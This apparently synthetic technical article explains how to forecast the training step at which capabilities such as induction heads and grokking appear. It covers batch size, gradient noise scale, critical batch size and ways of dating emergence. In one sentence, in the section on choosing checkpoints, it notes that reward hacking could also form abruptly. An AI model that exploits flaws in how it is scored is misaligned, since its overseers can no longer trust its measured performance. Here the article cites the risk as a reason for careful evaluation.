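# Forecasting when capabilities appear during training from batch size, gradient noise and other optimizer settings

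## Steps, tokens and abrupt changes in training

Forecasting when a capability appears means predicting, from settings chosen before a neural network starts to train, when in training the network will first show that capability. Most of the research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Much of what it learns builds up gradually, but some abilities appear abruptly. The model fails at a task for thousands of updates and then succeeds within a short stretch of training. Anyone who plans to test a model partway through training needs some idea of when these abrupt changes will happen.

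### One small run in numbers

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In one training step, the software runs the network on a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the error would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights in the direction that should reduce the error. Each step changes the weights once, regardless of how much text is in the batch.

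In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small models, including a two-layer model with 50 million weights that they trained on one billion tokens. Each step used 16 sequences (the batch size) of 1,024 tokens (the context length), or 16,384 tokens, so the run took about 61,000 steps. The table compares this run with Pythia, a public suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built for studying how models change during training.

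| | Small run | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size (sequences) | 16 | 1,024 |
| Context length (tokens) | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Tokens per step | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| Total tokens | 1 billion | about 300 billion |
| Total steps | about 61,000 | 143,000 |
| Steps per billion tokens | about 61,000 | about 477 |

Step 1,000 falls 16 million tokens into the small run and 2.1 billion tokens into a Pythia run, so a step number means little without the number of tokens per step. Some runs also change their batch size partway through. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, DeepSeek-V3 started at 12.6 million tokens per step and moved to 62.9 million after roughly 469 billion tokens. Its first 469 billion tokens therefore took about 37,000 steps, and the next 469 billion would take about 7,500. Larger batches also give a more accurate gradient, but only up to a point called the critical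 batch size. Researchers often estimate it from the gradient noise scale, which measures how much the gradients of single examples differ.

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. In the small run, it rose to a peak of 0.0005 during warmup, the first 1% of training (about 610 steps), and then decayed along a cosine curve. Hugging Face gives the usual reason for this shape, which is that large steps help while the model is far from a good solution but cause instability near one. Another common schedule holds the rate constant after warmup and lowers it only in the last 10 to 20% of training. Under both schedules, a step early in warmup changes the weights much less than a step at the peak, and a step count alone doesn't account for this difference.

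Most language models are trained with some version of Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, which cancels out the size of the gradient, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. A weight therefore moves by about one learning rate per step if its gradient keeps the same sign, and hardly moves if the sign keeps changing. At the small run's peak rate, a thousand Adam steps could move a weight by at most about 0.5. This is one reason to expect the learning rate and the number of steps to matter together, although it doesn't establish how far the weights must move before a given ability forms.

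Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, an optimizer that separates this pull from the gradient update. In the widely used PyTorch implementation, described in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), each step multiplies the weights by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight-decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and the small run's coefficient of 0.1, the factor is 0.99995. A weight that received no gradient would take 20,000 steps at this learning rate to shrink to 37% of its starting value.

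### Why a smooth loss can hide a sudden change

Training loss is the error that the optimizer is designed to reduce. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of the small run's 50,257 possible tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. The loss usually falls in a smooth curve when plotted against steps.

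The overall loss is an average, though, so it can hide abrupt changes. Suppose an ability matters for one token in ten thousand, and the loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.5 within a few hundred steps. The overall loss falls by 0.00045, too little to notice on a plot. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split the loss into contributions from groups of similar examples and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English text that averaging had hidden.

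In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct next token on individual prompts. It stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. When they forced the attention patterns (explained below) from just after the jump onto the model from just before it, they recovered most of the missing performance. The jump was therefore more than an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring. It is harder to tell how sudden it was, because Pythia's saved copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and a change spread over several hundred steps would look the same.

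### Induction heads

The best-studied abrupt change in language models involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens so far and copies information from those with the largest weights. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and it relies on a second head in an earlier layer to do so.

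Suppose the input is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and each word is one token. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the token just before it. At "sat", it adds to the model's internal representation the information that the preceding token was "cat". In a later layer, the induction head at the final "cat" compares the current token with this information at earlier positions, finds the match at "sat", attends there, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. If the model then outputs "sat", the same two operations lead to "on".

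The mechanism works equally well on a random string of tokens repeated twice, and researchers use such strings to detect it because knowledge of English doesn't help there. A one-layer transformer of the standard design cannot form induction heads. In the example, a head without the label from an earlier layer can match on the content of "sat" but has no information about what came before it. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia needed both a previous-token head and a copying head for a repetition task. This plausibly explains the abruptness, since either half of the mechanism does little alone.

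The classic evidence on timing comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which examined 34 transformers at points throughout training. It measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a sequence with the loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. So many predictions changed at once that this transition, unlike most, was visible as a bump in the overall loss curve. Olsson and colleagues called it a phase change and saw it in every model with more than one layer, up to 13 billion weights, but never in the ordinary one-layer models.

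Two experiments support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. In the first, a change to the architecture let a single head match on the preceding token. One-layer models, which otherwise lacked in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In the second, removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the evidence is mostly correlational.

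The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a poor guide to other runs. For the first 2,048 steps, all of these models processed about a million tokens per step, and models that shared a dataset were trained on it in the same order. The agreement across model sizes is therefore weak evidence of what happens at another batch size. Aoyama and colleagues cite a separate set of experiments in which induction heads formed anywhere between 64 million and 2 billion tokens.

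### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described a different way that a capability can appear late in training. They trained a small transformer to fill in arithmetic tables, including one for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. So 10 divided by 3 is 68, because 3 times 68 is 204, and subtracting 97 twice leaves 10. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, with nothing to indicate that 11 comes after 10. They trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the other half.

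Accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations showed very little sign of success until 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only near 1,000,000. This late generalization, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called grokking, and the number of steps in between is the grokking delay. The thousandfold delay is an extreme case. Power and colleagues left out weight decay in that experiment to emphasize how late generalization can come, whereas most of their other runs used AdamW with a weight-decay coefficient of 1 and stopped at 100,000 steps. Weight decay cut the data needed for generalization by more than half compared with most other changes they tried. In one task, when the training set held 25 to 30% of all equations, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%.

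Grokking and the induction-head transition have little in common beyond their abruptness. The models that Olsson's team trained never saw the same text twice, so the token count also measured how much new data they had seen. A grokking network trains repeatedly on the same few thousand equations, so steps are a more natural measure of training time. The signs also differ, because during grokking the training score is already near its maximum and gives no warning. It is unclear how common grokking is outside arithmetic tasks like these. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, but they did so deliberately, and they could also eliminate it from the arithmetic tasks.

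### Choosing when to look

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. If nobody saved one around the time of a transition, evaluators can study that transition only by training the model again. Aoyama and colleagues ran into this problem with OLMo, another public family of models. OLMo has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and by the first one the model had already trained on 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch induction heads forming. Pythia's early checkpoints are closer together, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, but after that they also come every 1,000 steps. Evaluators can therefore place an event between steps 1,000 and 2,000 only within a range of 2.1 billion tokens. The larger models in the 2022 study had checkpoints at doubling step counts, so most of them had only one inside the window of the phase change.

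When a team plans a training run, it knows the batch size, the context length, the learning rate and its schedule, and the weight decay. It does not yet know the loss curve or the attention patterns, which exist only once training is under way. These measurements may well be better predictors, but they come too late for a team that must choose its checkpoints in advance. Predicting the timing also matters for safety. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that if abilities can form abruptly, so can undesired behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its designers score it.

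Optimizer settings bear most directly on when a capability appears. Whether it appears at all can depend on the architecture, as with one-layer transformers, or on the task. For one formula, Power and colleagues' network failed to generalize within the allotted steps even when it trained on 95% of the table. Chance can also matter. Some of the smaller Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues tested never solved the repetition task, while others of the same size, with different random starting weights, did. A forecast date is therefore conditional on the capability appearing.

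"Emergence" often refers to the model size at which a capability appears. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2022 catalogue of more than 100 such abilities, including arithmetic from a few worked examples, which appears at about 13 billion weights. These thresholds come from comparing models of different sizes, so an evaluator cannot use them to decide at which step of a 13-billion-weight run to look for arithmetic. They can also mislead about timing, because larger models acquired abilities earlier on average in the tests by Baherwani and colleagues. If the only test came at the end of training, a small model that needed another 50,000 steps would look too small. Induction heads may be an exception, since Aoyama and colleagues found no significant effect of model size on when these heads form.

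Knowing the order in which skills emerge does not tell an evaluator at which training step each one will appear. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and found that skills emerged in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models. The step also depends on what the evaluator measures. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, showed that Pythia models encode whether a subject is singular or plural before their outputs use that information. Two observers of the same run could therefore report different steps for the same piece of grammar if one measured the model's internal representations and the other its outputs.

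## Defining the event whose date is to be forecast

The forecast "induction heads will form at step 3,000" is neither true nor false until someone defines what counts as forming. The definition needs a score, a rule for turning the score's curve into a date, and a set of checkpoints at which to measure the score. Each of these choices can change the date, and for the small run described earlier, the choice of score alone can change it by a factor of three.

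### Four scores for the same mechanism

Aoyama and colleagues measured induction heads in four ways, all on sequences of n random tokens followed by an exact copy. They set n to 50 or half the context length, whichever was smaller. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the token at position i, and each sum runs over the copy, from i = n + 1 to 2n.

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends. At position i, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of xᵢ. That occurrence was at position i − n, so the right target is at i − n + 1. If a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j, the score is the average weight on the target:

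prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σ a(i, i − n + 1)

A head that puts all its attention on the right token scores 1. Aoyama and colleagues tracked the highest-scoring head in each model.

Logit attribution measures how the head's output affects the prediction. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Each head contributes to these logits. If z is the head's output, W the output matrix of its attention layer and U the matrix that produces the logits, the direct contribution is:

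c = (zW)U

This has one entry per vocabulary token. The researchers centred the entries, normalized the positive ones, and compared the entry for the correct next token with those for the other tokens in the test sequence. The measure leaves out any influence the head has through later layers.

The other two scores concern the whole model's predictions. Recall accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's most likely token, f, is the correct one:

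recall accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[f(tokens before i) = xᵢ]

The bracket counts as 1 when the equation holds and 0 otherwise. Mean rank is the average place of the correct token when the model's whole vocabulary is sorted from most to least likely:

mean rank = (1/n) Σ rank(xᵢ)

Accuracy misses any progress made before the correct token ranks first. If that token moves from 50,257th place to second, the mean rank improves enormously but accuracy stays at zero. In a sample run, accuracy rose slightly later than the other three scores. At a batch size of 512, accuracy falsely suggested that the model had failed to learn the task, although the mean rank improved abruptly.

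Published regressions show how much the forecast depends on the score used to define emergence. Aoyama and colleagues predicted the emergence point from the batch size B and the context length C, using the formula steps = e^α × B^β × C^γ and fitting it separately for each score. The table gives the predictions of the four fits for a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024.

| Score | α | β | γ | Steps | Tokens |
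|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | 13.2630 | −0.3689 | −0.6155 | about 2,900 | 48 million |
| Logit attribution | 13.5904 | −0.3752 | −0.6475 | about 3,200 | 52 million |
| Mean rank | 12.7138 | −0.4880 | −0.4656 | about 3,400 | 56 million |
| Recall accuracy | 16.2837 | −0.5922 | −0.7957 | about 9,200 | 151 million |

The coefficients come from the paper, and the step and token counts are calculated here from those coefficients. For prefix matching, the exponent is 13.2630 − 0.3689 × ln 16 − 0.6155 × ln 1,024, or about 7.974, and e raised to that power is about 2,900.

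A forecast of step 3,000 would therefore be nearly right for the attention score and more than 6,000 steps too early for accuracy. This gap is much larger than the random variation between runs. Across three random seeds at these settings, the date from the attention score had a standard deviation of about 7%. The ratio between the two dates also changes with the settings. At Pythia's batch size and context length, the same two formulas give about 410 and 450 steps.

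The right score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The attention score shows when the mechanism starts to form, and accuracy shows when the model can reliably repeat a sequence. It would be a mistake to use a law fitted to the attention score to schedule a test of accuracy.

### Turning a curve into a date

Researchers also date the same curve by different rules. A score called copy advantage measures, in nats, how much better a model predicts random tokens when they repeat. Suppose it stays at 0 until step 1,000, climbs along a symmetrical S-curve to 8 nats at step 2,000, and then stays level.

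Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to such a curve, one each for the initial flat stretch, the rise and the plateau. They define the emergence point as the knot, or join, between the first two segments, which would fall a little after step 1,000 in the invented run. Some earlier work used the point of steepest slope, which would be step 1,500. Other earlier work used the first crossing of a fixed threshold, which would be at about step 1,300 for a threshold of 2 nats.

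Only the threshold rule gives a date during training. A knot depends on the shape of the later curve, and the steepest slope can't be identified until the curve has flattened. But a threshold has to be higher than the score chance would produce, which depends on the settings. With a context length of 4, a head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens gives each one 0.25. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that ruling out chance at the 1% level required a prefix-matching score of at least 0.72 at a context length of 4, 0.35 at 8 and 0.16 at 16.

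Another rule dates the event at a fixed fraction of the run's own maximum. This adapts to runs with different plateaus, but a single outlier can change the date. In the invented run, half the maximum is 4 nats, which the curve reaches at step 1,500. Suppose one odd reading at step 50,000 is 18 nats. Half the maximum is then 9 nats, which the plateau never reaches, so the rule moves the event to step 50,000.

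In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) committed in advance to a rule of 50% of each run's maximum, but a late outlier in one of the Pythia runs broke the rule without any obvious sign of trouble. The same kind of rule had already failed in Howe's grokking experiments. For the language models trained afterwards, Howe defined the event as a copy advantage of at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations, so one noisy reading could not trigger it. Even without outliers, the fractional rule is awkward for forecasting because the date isn't final until the run ends, and extending the run can change it.

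Baherwani and colleagues used the simplest rule, dating a capability to the first checkpoint at which the model answers a single prompt correctly. They count an answer as correct if the right token is the model's most likely next token, the one it would produce under greedy sampling. The date therefore depends on the prompt. When they tried several prompts for the same copying task, the dates differed, even though most models used many of the same attention heads across prompts. A forecast for "copying" would need to specify a set of prompts and the share of them the model must answer correctly.

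Their method also assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has gained it. This let them find the date by binary search, with about eight evaluations per run instead of 154, and they checked that the assumption held for their tasks. It doesn't always hold, since Howe found that the best prefix-matching score in the 70-million-weight Pythia model fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A definition therefore has to specify whether a first crossing of the threshold is enough or whether the score must stay above it.

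### Checkpoints only bracket the event

An evaluator who works from saved checkpoints can only place the event between a checkpoint without the capability and a later one with it. Pythia, for example, has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. Howe reports a copy advantage of 0.022 nats at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) and 9.7 nats at step 1,000 (2.1 billion). The event happened somewhere in those 488 steps, so the evaluator can't tell whether a forecast of step 600 or one of step 900 is closer.

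Baherwani and colleagues report the midpoint of such a gap, which here would be step 756. This is a reasonable estimate, but it could be off by up to 244 steps, or about 510 million tokens. Howe also found that all five Pythia runs in the study made the jump in this same gap, but their dates could still differ by hundreds of steps.

Checkpoint spacing causes the largest relative error in an event's date early in training. Up to step 2,000, each Pythia checkpoint comes at about twice the step of the one before, whereas around step 100,000 consecutive checkpoints are only 1% apart. Induction heads form in the early period, when the relative gaps are large.

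Fitting a curve doesn't solve this problem. A knot can fall between two checkpoints, but its exact position is interpolated. In their runs, Aoyama and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million, and every 100 million after that. In the worked example, the date for prefix matching falls between checkpoints at about steps 2,440 and 3,050, and the date for recall accuracy between about 6,100 and 12,200. These ranges don't overlap, so the spacing can't explain the difference between the two scores' dates, but it does make "9,200" a much rougher figure than it appears.

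### Whether the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many reported jumps in capability come from the way researchers score the model. This calls into question the assumption made so far, that something abrupt happens and needs a date.

Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, this probability rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the expected number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Exact-match scoring therefore makes steady improvement look late and sudden. Small test sets add to the effect, since a model with an accuracy of 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

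Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the sharp jumps between model sizes became smooth curves. When they kept exact-match scoring but used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities an earlier annotator had listed in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and one that gives a point only when the model's top choice among several options is correct.

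They compared finished models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to training steps. Suppose an evaluator dates an ability to the step where exact-match accuracy reaches 50%. The per-digit accuracy p must then reach 0.5 for a one-digit answer, 0.87 for five digits and 0.93 for ten. If p rose evenly from 0 to 1 over 100,000 steps, the dates would be about steps 50,000, 87,000 and 93,000, although nothing particular happens inside the model at any of those steps.

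The paper says explicitly that language models may still have emergent abilities, and later evidence suggests that some do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, which were followed through training. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, all three scored near the 25% expected from guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The turning point remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct choice, a continuous measure. The improvement had a clear start but was gradual, so it is stronger evidence that the ability has a start date than that it appears suddenly.

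Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, compared models that differed only in their random seeds. They took a small pretrained model, randomized its last attention layer and output layer, and trained 80 versions on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU data, the results split into two groups even when measured by continuous loss, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't create the gap. But the lower group's accuracy was near zero, well below guessing, because those models hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Using this score to date the appearance of "exam knowledge" would therefore give the date when a model learned the answer format.

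Baherwani and colleagues successfully transplanted attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints, a result that is hard to explain as a scoring effect. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's language, including word length and vocabulary. These measures don't depend on a pass mark, but for the same reason they don't show which ability has appeared.

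*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes sharp changes with gradual causes. In some controlled experiments, many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the abrupt change. During grokking, the mechanism that generalizes grows throughout the long plateau, before test accuracy rises. In such cases, the change in output may have a fairly precise date even though the mechanism behind it develops too gradually to have one.

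Conversely, a continuous metric can hide a jump. Averaging over unrelated examples is one cause, but Kangaslahti and colleagues also found sudden changes within groups of similar examples whose loss curves stayed smooth. The changes appeared only along particular directions in the model's weight space. One group involved predicting "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Replacing accuracy with loss is therefore a good check, but a smooth loss curve does not rule out an abrupt change.

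A forecast can date a jump without settling whether the jump is "real". Different dating rules give similar answers when the change is abrupt, but when it is gradual, the date depends heavily on the threshold. In that case the forecast should give two dates, such as the steps at which the score reaches 10% and 90% of a fixed target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends further checks before anyone claims a jump, such as varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. Those checks would also show how much the date depends on one version of the test.

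### A definition that someone else can apply

A usable definition for induction might read: "The event is the first saved checkpoint at which the copy advantage, averaged over 1,000 random sequences of 50 tokens and their repeats, is at least 2 nats and remains so at the next checkpoint. The date is the interval from the previous checkpoint to this one, in steps and in tokens. If no checkpoint qualifies by step 143,000, the event did not occur in this run."

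Each part of this definition affects whether a forecast is judged correct. The number and length of the test sequences determine how noisy the score is, and the second checkpoint keeps one stray score from counting as the event. Giving both steps and tokens allows comparison with runs at other batch sizes. Under the last sentence, a forecaster can't treat a missing event as merely late. For a capability tested with written prompts, the definition would also need the exact prompts, how the model chooses its answer, and the required share of correct answers. The evaluator has to fix all of this before seeing the run's scores, because a threshold chosen afterwards can make almost any forecast look accurate.

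## Estimating how batch size changes the number of steps

An evaluator who knows when a capability appeared in one run may want to predict when it will appear in another run with a larger batch. The new run should need fewer steps because larger batches give more accurate gradients, and the size of the reduction depends on how noisy the gradients are. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives a formula for the number of steps a model needs to reach a given loss. Using the formula to predict when a capability will appear requires a further assumption, and later experiments have cast doubt on some of the formula's inputs.

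### The best step from a noisy gradient

The derivation starts with a single step. Let θ be the model's weights, L(θ) the loss averaged over all possible training data, and G the gradient of that loss. If the optimizer moves the weights against a direction V with learning rate ε, the new loss is approximately

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − εGᵀV + ½ε²VᵀHV

The term GᵀV measures how well the step lines up with the true gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The approximation is quadratic because it omits terms beyond ε².

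The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), sets V to the average gradient of B examples. This average equals G plus a random error. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, the covariance of the average is Σ/B, and the expected loss after the step is

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so tr(HΣ) is the total gradient noise weighted by curvature. Noise leaves the middle term alone, because the step still points the right way on average, but it makes long steps more costly. The learning rate that minimizes the expected loss is

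ε_best = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where ε_max = |G|²/GᵀHG and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG

At this learning rate, each step lowers the loss by ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where ΔL_max is the reduction from a step with a perfect gradient.

B_noise is the full form of the gradient noise scale. When the batch size equals B_noise, a step achieves half the improvement of one that uses the noise-free gradient. A batch a quarter that size achieves 20% of that improvement, and one four times that size achieves 80%.

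The Hessian of a large model is expensive to compute. If the curvature were the same in every direction, H would cancel out and leave the simple noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

The simple form of the gradient noise scale is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they used the simple form for most of their experiments because it is much easier to measure.

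### From one step to a whole run

To match the improvement from one perfect step, a run at batch size B needs 1 + B_noise/B steps, which use B + B_noise examples. Adding these up over a run with a constant noise scale gives the trade-off between steps and data:

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, and E is the number of examples needed. S_min is the number of steps needed with very large batches, and E_min is the number of examples needed with very small batches. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Researchers find B_crit by training at many batch sizes and fitting this curve, whereas they compute the noise scale from gradients alone. According to the theory, B_crit and the noise scale should be about equal.

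The table applies the formulas to an invented case in which S_min is 1,000 steps and B_crit is 256 sequences.

| Batch size | Steps | Sequences | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17,000 | 272,000 | −0.94 |
| 64 | 5,000 | 320,000 | −0.80 |
| 256 | 2,000 | 512,000 | −0.50 |
| 1,024 | 1,250 | 1,280,000 | −0.20 |
| 4,096 | about 1,060 | 4,352,000 | −0.06 |

The local exponent is the percentage change in steps for a 1% increase in batch size. Differentiating ln S with respect to ln B gives

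d ln S / d ln B = −(B_crit/B) / (1 + B_crit/B) = −1 / (1 + B/B_crit)

For very small batches the exponent is close to −1, so doubling the batch roughly halves the steps and leaves the token count about the same. For very large batches it is close to 0, so doubling the batch barely changes the step count and roughly doubles the tokens. The point at which a capability appears therefore stays about the same in tokens across runs with small batches, and in steps across runs with large ones. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues uses one fixed exponent, so it can match this curve only over a limited range of batch sizes.

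### Measuring the noise scale with two batch sizes

The simple noise scale needs |G|² and tr(Σ), and neither is directly visible in a noisy gradient. But the squared length of a batch gradient has a known average:

average of |G_B|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

Measuring it at a small and a large batch size gives two equations with two unknowns:

|G|² = (B_large |G_large|² − B_small |G_small|²) / (B_large − B_small)

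tr(Σ) = (|G_small|² − |G_large|²) / (1/B_small − 1/B_large)

Suppose the gradient's average squared length is 0.54 for batches of 8 and 0.1025 for batches of 64. Then |G|² = (6.56 − 4.32)/56 = 0.04 and tr(Σ) = 0.4375/0.109375 = 4, so the simple noise scale is 4/0.04 = 100 examples.

This takes almost no extra computation in a run spread over several processors. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch before the software averages them, so both lengths are already available. But the estimate of |G|² is the difference between two noisy numbers, and a single estimate can be negative. McCandlish and colleagues therefore kept separate running averages of the numerator and denominator and divided only afterwards.

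The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. In one experiment, McCandlish and colleagues briefly reduced the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16 during training. The noise scale rose by a factor of 16, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. They explain this by proposing that a high learning rate keeps the weights further up the sides of a valley in the loss, where the gradient is larger relative to its variance. In *OpenGNS*, a public dataset of 433 training runs, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's noise scale changed by nearly a factor of ten when they raised the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16. Runs with well-tuned learning rates had very similar noise scales, even when their batch sizes differed by a factor of 16.

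A team needs a pilot run with a well-tuned learning rate to measure the noise scale, because the noise scale isn't a setting in the training configuration. The pilot can use a small batch.

### From a loss target to an emergence date

The trade-off curve dates the step at which a model reaches a certain loss. It applies to a capability only if the capability appears at a fixed place on a path through the space of possible weights, and batch size changes only how fast the model moves along that path. If a run with perfect gradients would reach the event at step s, a run at batch size B then reaches it at step s(1 + B_crit/B). An evaluator who has seen the event at step S₁ with batch size B₁ can predict the step for batch size B₂:

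S₂ = S₁ × (1 + B_crit/B₂) / (1 + B_crit/B₁)

Suppose the event came at step 3,000 with a batch of 16 sequences, and the next run will use 256. If the critical batch size is 10 sequences, the prediction is about step 1,920. If it is 100, the prediction is step 575, and if it is 1,000, step 232. For any critical batch size, the curve gives a prediction between step 188 and step 3,000. That range will contain the event if the assumption holds, but it is too wide to place more than a few checkpoints well.

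The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Well-tuned runs had similar noise scales, which McCandlish and colleagues take as a sign that the runs' paths are similar "in some sense". Du and colleagues found that exam scores began to rise at about the same loss in three models, which also fits the assumption, but they compared model sizes, not batch sizes.

The assumption could fail in several ways. Gradient noise might lead a small-batch run to a different solution. An ability that depends on rare examples might not appear until the model has seen enough of them, so the token count would determine when it appears at every batch size. If warmup lasts a fixed number of steps, a model trained with a larger batch reaches a given token count earlier in the warmup.

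Even if the path is the same, different metrics can have different critical batch sizes. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports on models trained on records of users' actions. For each metric, the researchers found the first step at which it crossed a target and fitted the trade-off curve. The critical batch size was about 570 for both loss and recall, which measures how often the right item appears among the model's top ten. It was only about 190 for ranking metrics that give extra credit for putting the right item near the top. Raising the batch size from 190 to 570 would halve the steps needed to reach the loss target, but would reduce the steps needed to reach the ranking target by only a third. A critical batch size measured on loss could therefore be badly wrong for a capability test.

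### When the critical batch size changes during training

The noise scale usually grows during training, although the formulas so far treat it as constant. As the model approaches a good solution, the average gradient shrinks while the variance between examples stays roughly the same. For an LSTM, an older type of language model, McCandlish and colleagues found a critical batch size of about 700 tokens early in training and an average of 100,000 over the run.

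With a changing noise scale, each small stretch of the path has its own value, and the total number of steps is the sum over all of them. Writing B_noise(u) for the noise scale after u perfect steps, an event at position s comes at step

S = ∫₀ˢ (1 + B_noise(u)/B) du = s(1 + B̄/B)

B̄ is the average noise scale on the path up to the event. An average over the whole run would be too high for an early event because it would include the higher noise scales that come later.

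For an image classifier, McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size grew as roughly 10√u. The average up to position s is then two-thirds of 10√s. For events at positions 100 and 10,000, the averages are about 67 and 667 examples. The events come at about steps 152 and 62,000 with a batch size of 128, and at about steps 113 and 23,000 with a batch size of 512. Quadrupling the batch therefore reduces the steps needed to reach the late event by 63%, but those needed to reach the early one by only 26%. The events stay in the same order but the spacing between them changes, so an evaluator can't divide the step number of every planned checkpoint by the same factor.

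If the batch size changes during the run, B also varies inside the sum, and the evaluator has to work out each part of the run separately.

### Testing the noise scale against the critical batch size

McCandlish and colleagues claimed only that the noise scale predicts the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude. The table shows some of their measurements. The units are images for the first three tasks, tokens for the language model and frames for the video game Dota.

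| Task | Critical batch size, early | Critical batch size, average | Simple noise scale, early | Simple noise scale, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying house numbers | 50 | 500 | 300 | 4,000 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 15,000 | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Reconstructing house-number images | 10 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Language model (LSTM) | 700 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

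The language model's noise scale was 1.5 times its critical batch size, which is close enough for many purposes. But the noise scale was eight times the critical batch size for classifying house numbers and a twentieth of it for reconstructing them. The researchers had no explanation for these differences. In newer networks, Aach and colleagues also found that the noise scale tended to be too high for image classification and too low for generating text and images, although they did only one run for each combination of settings.

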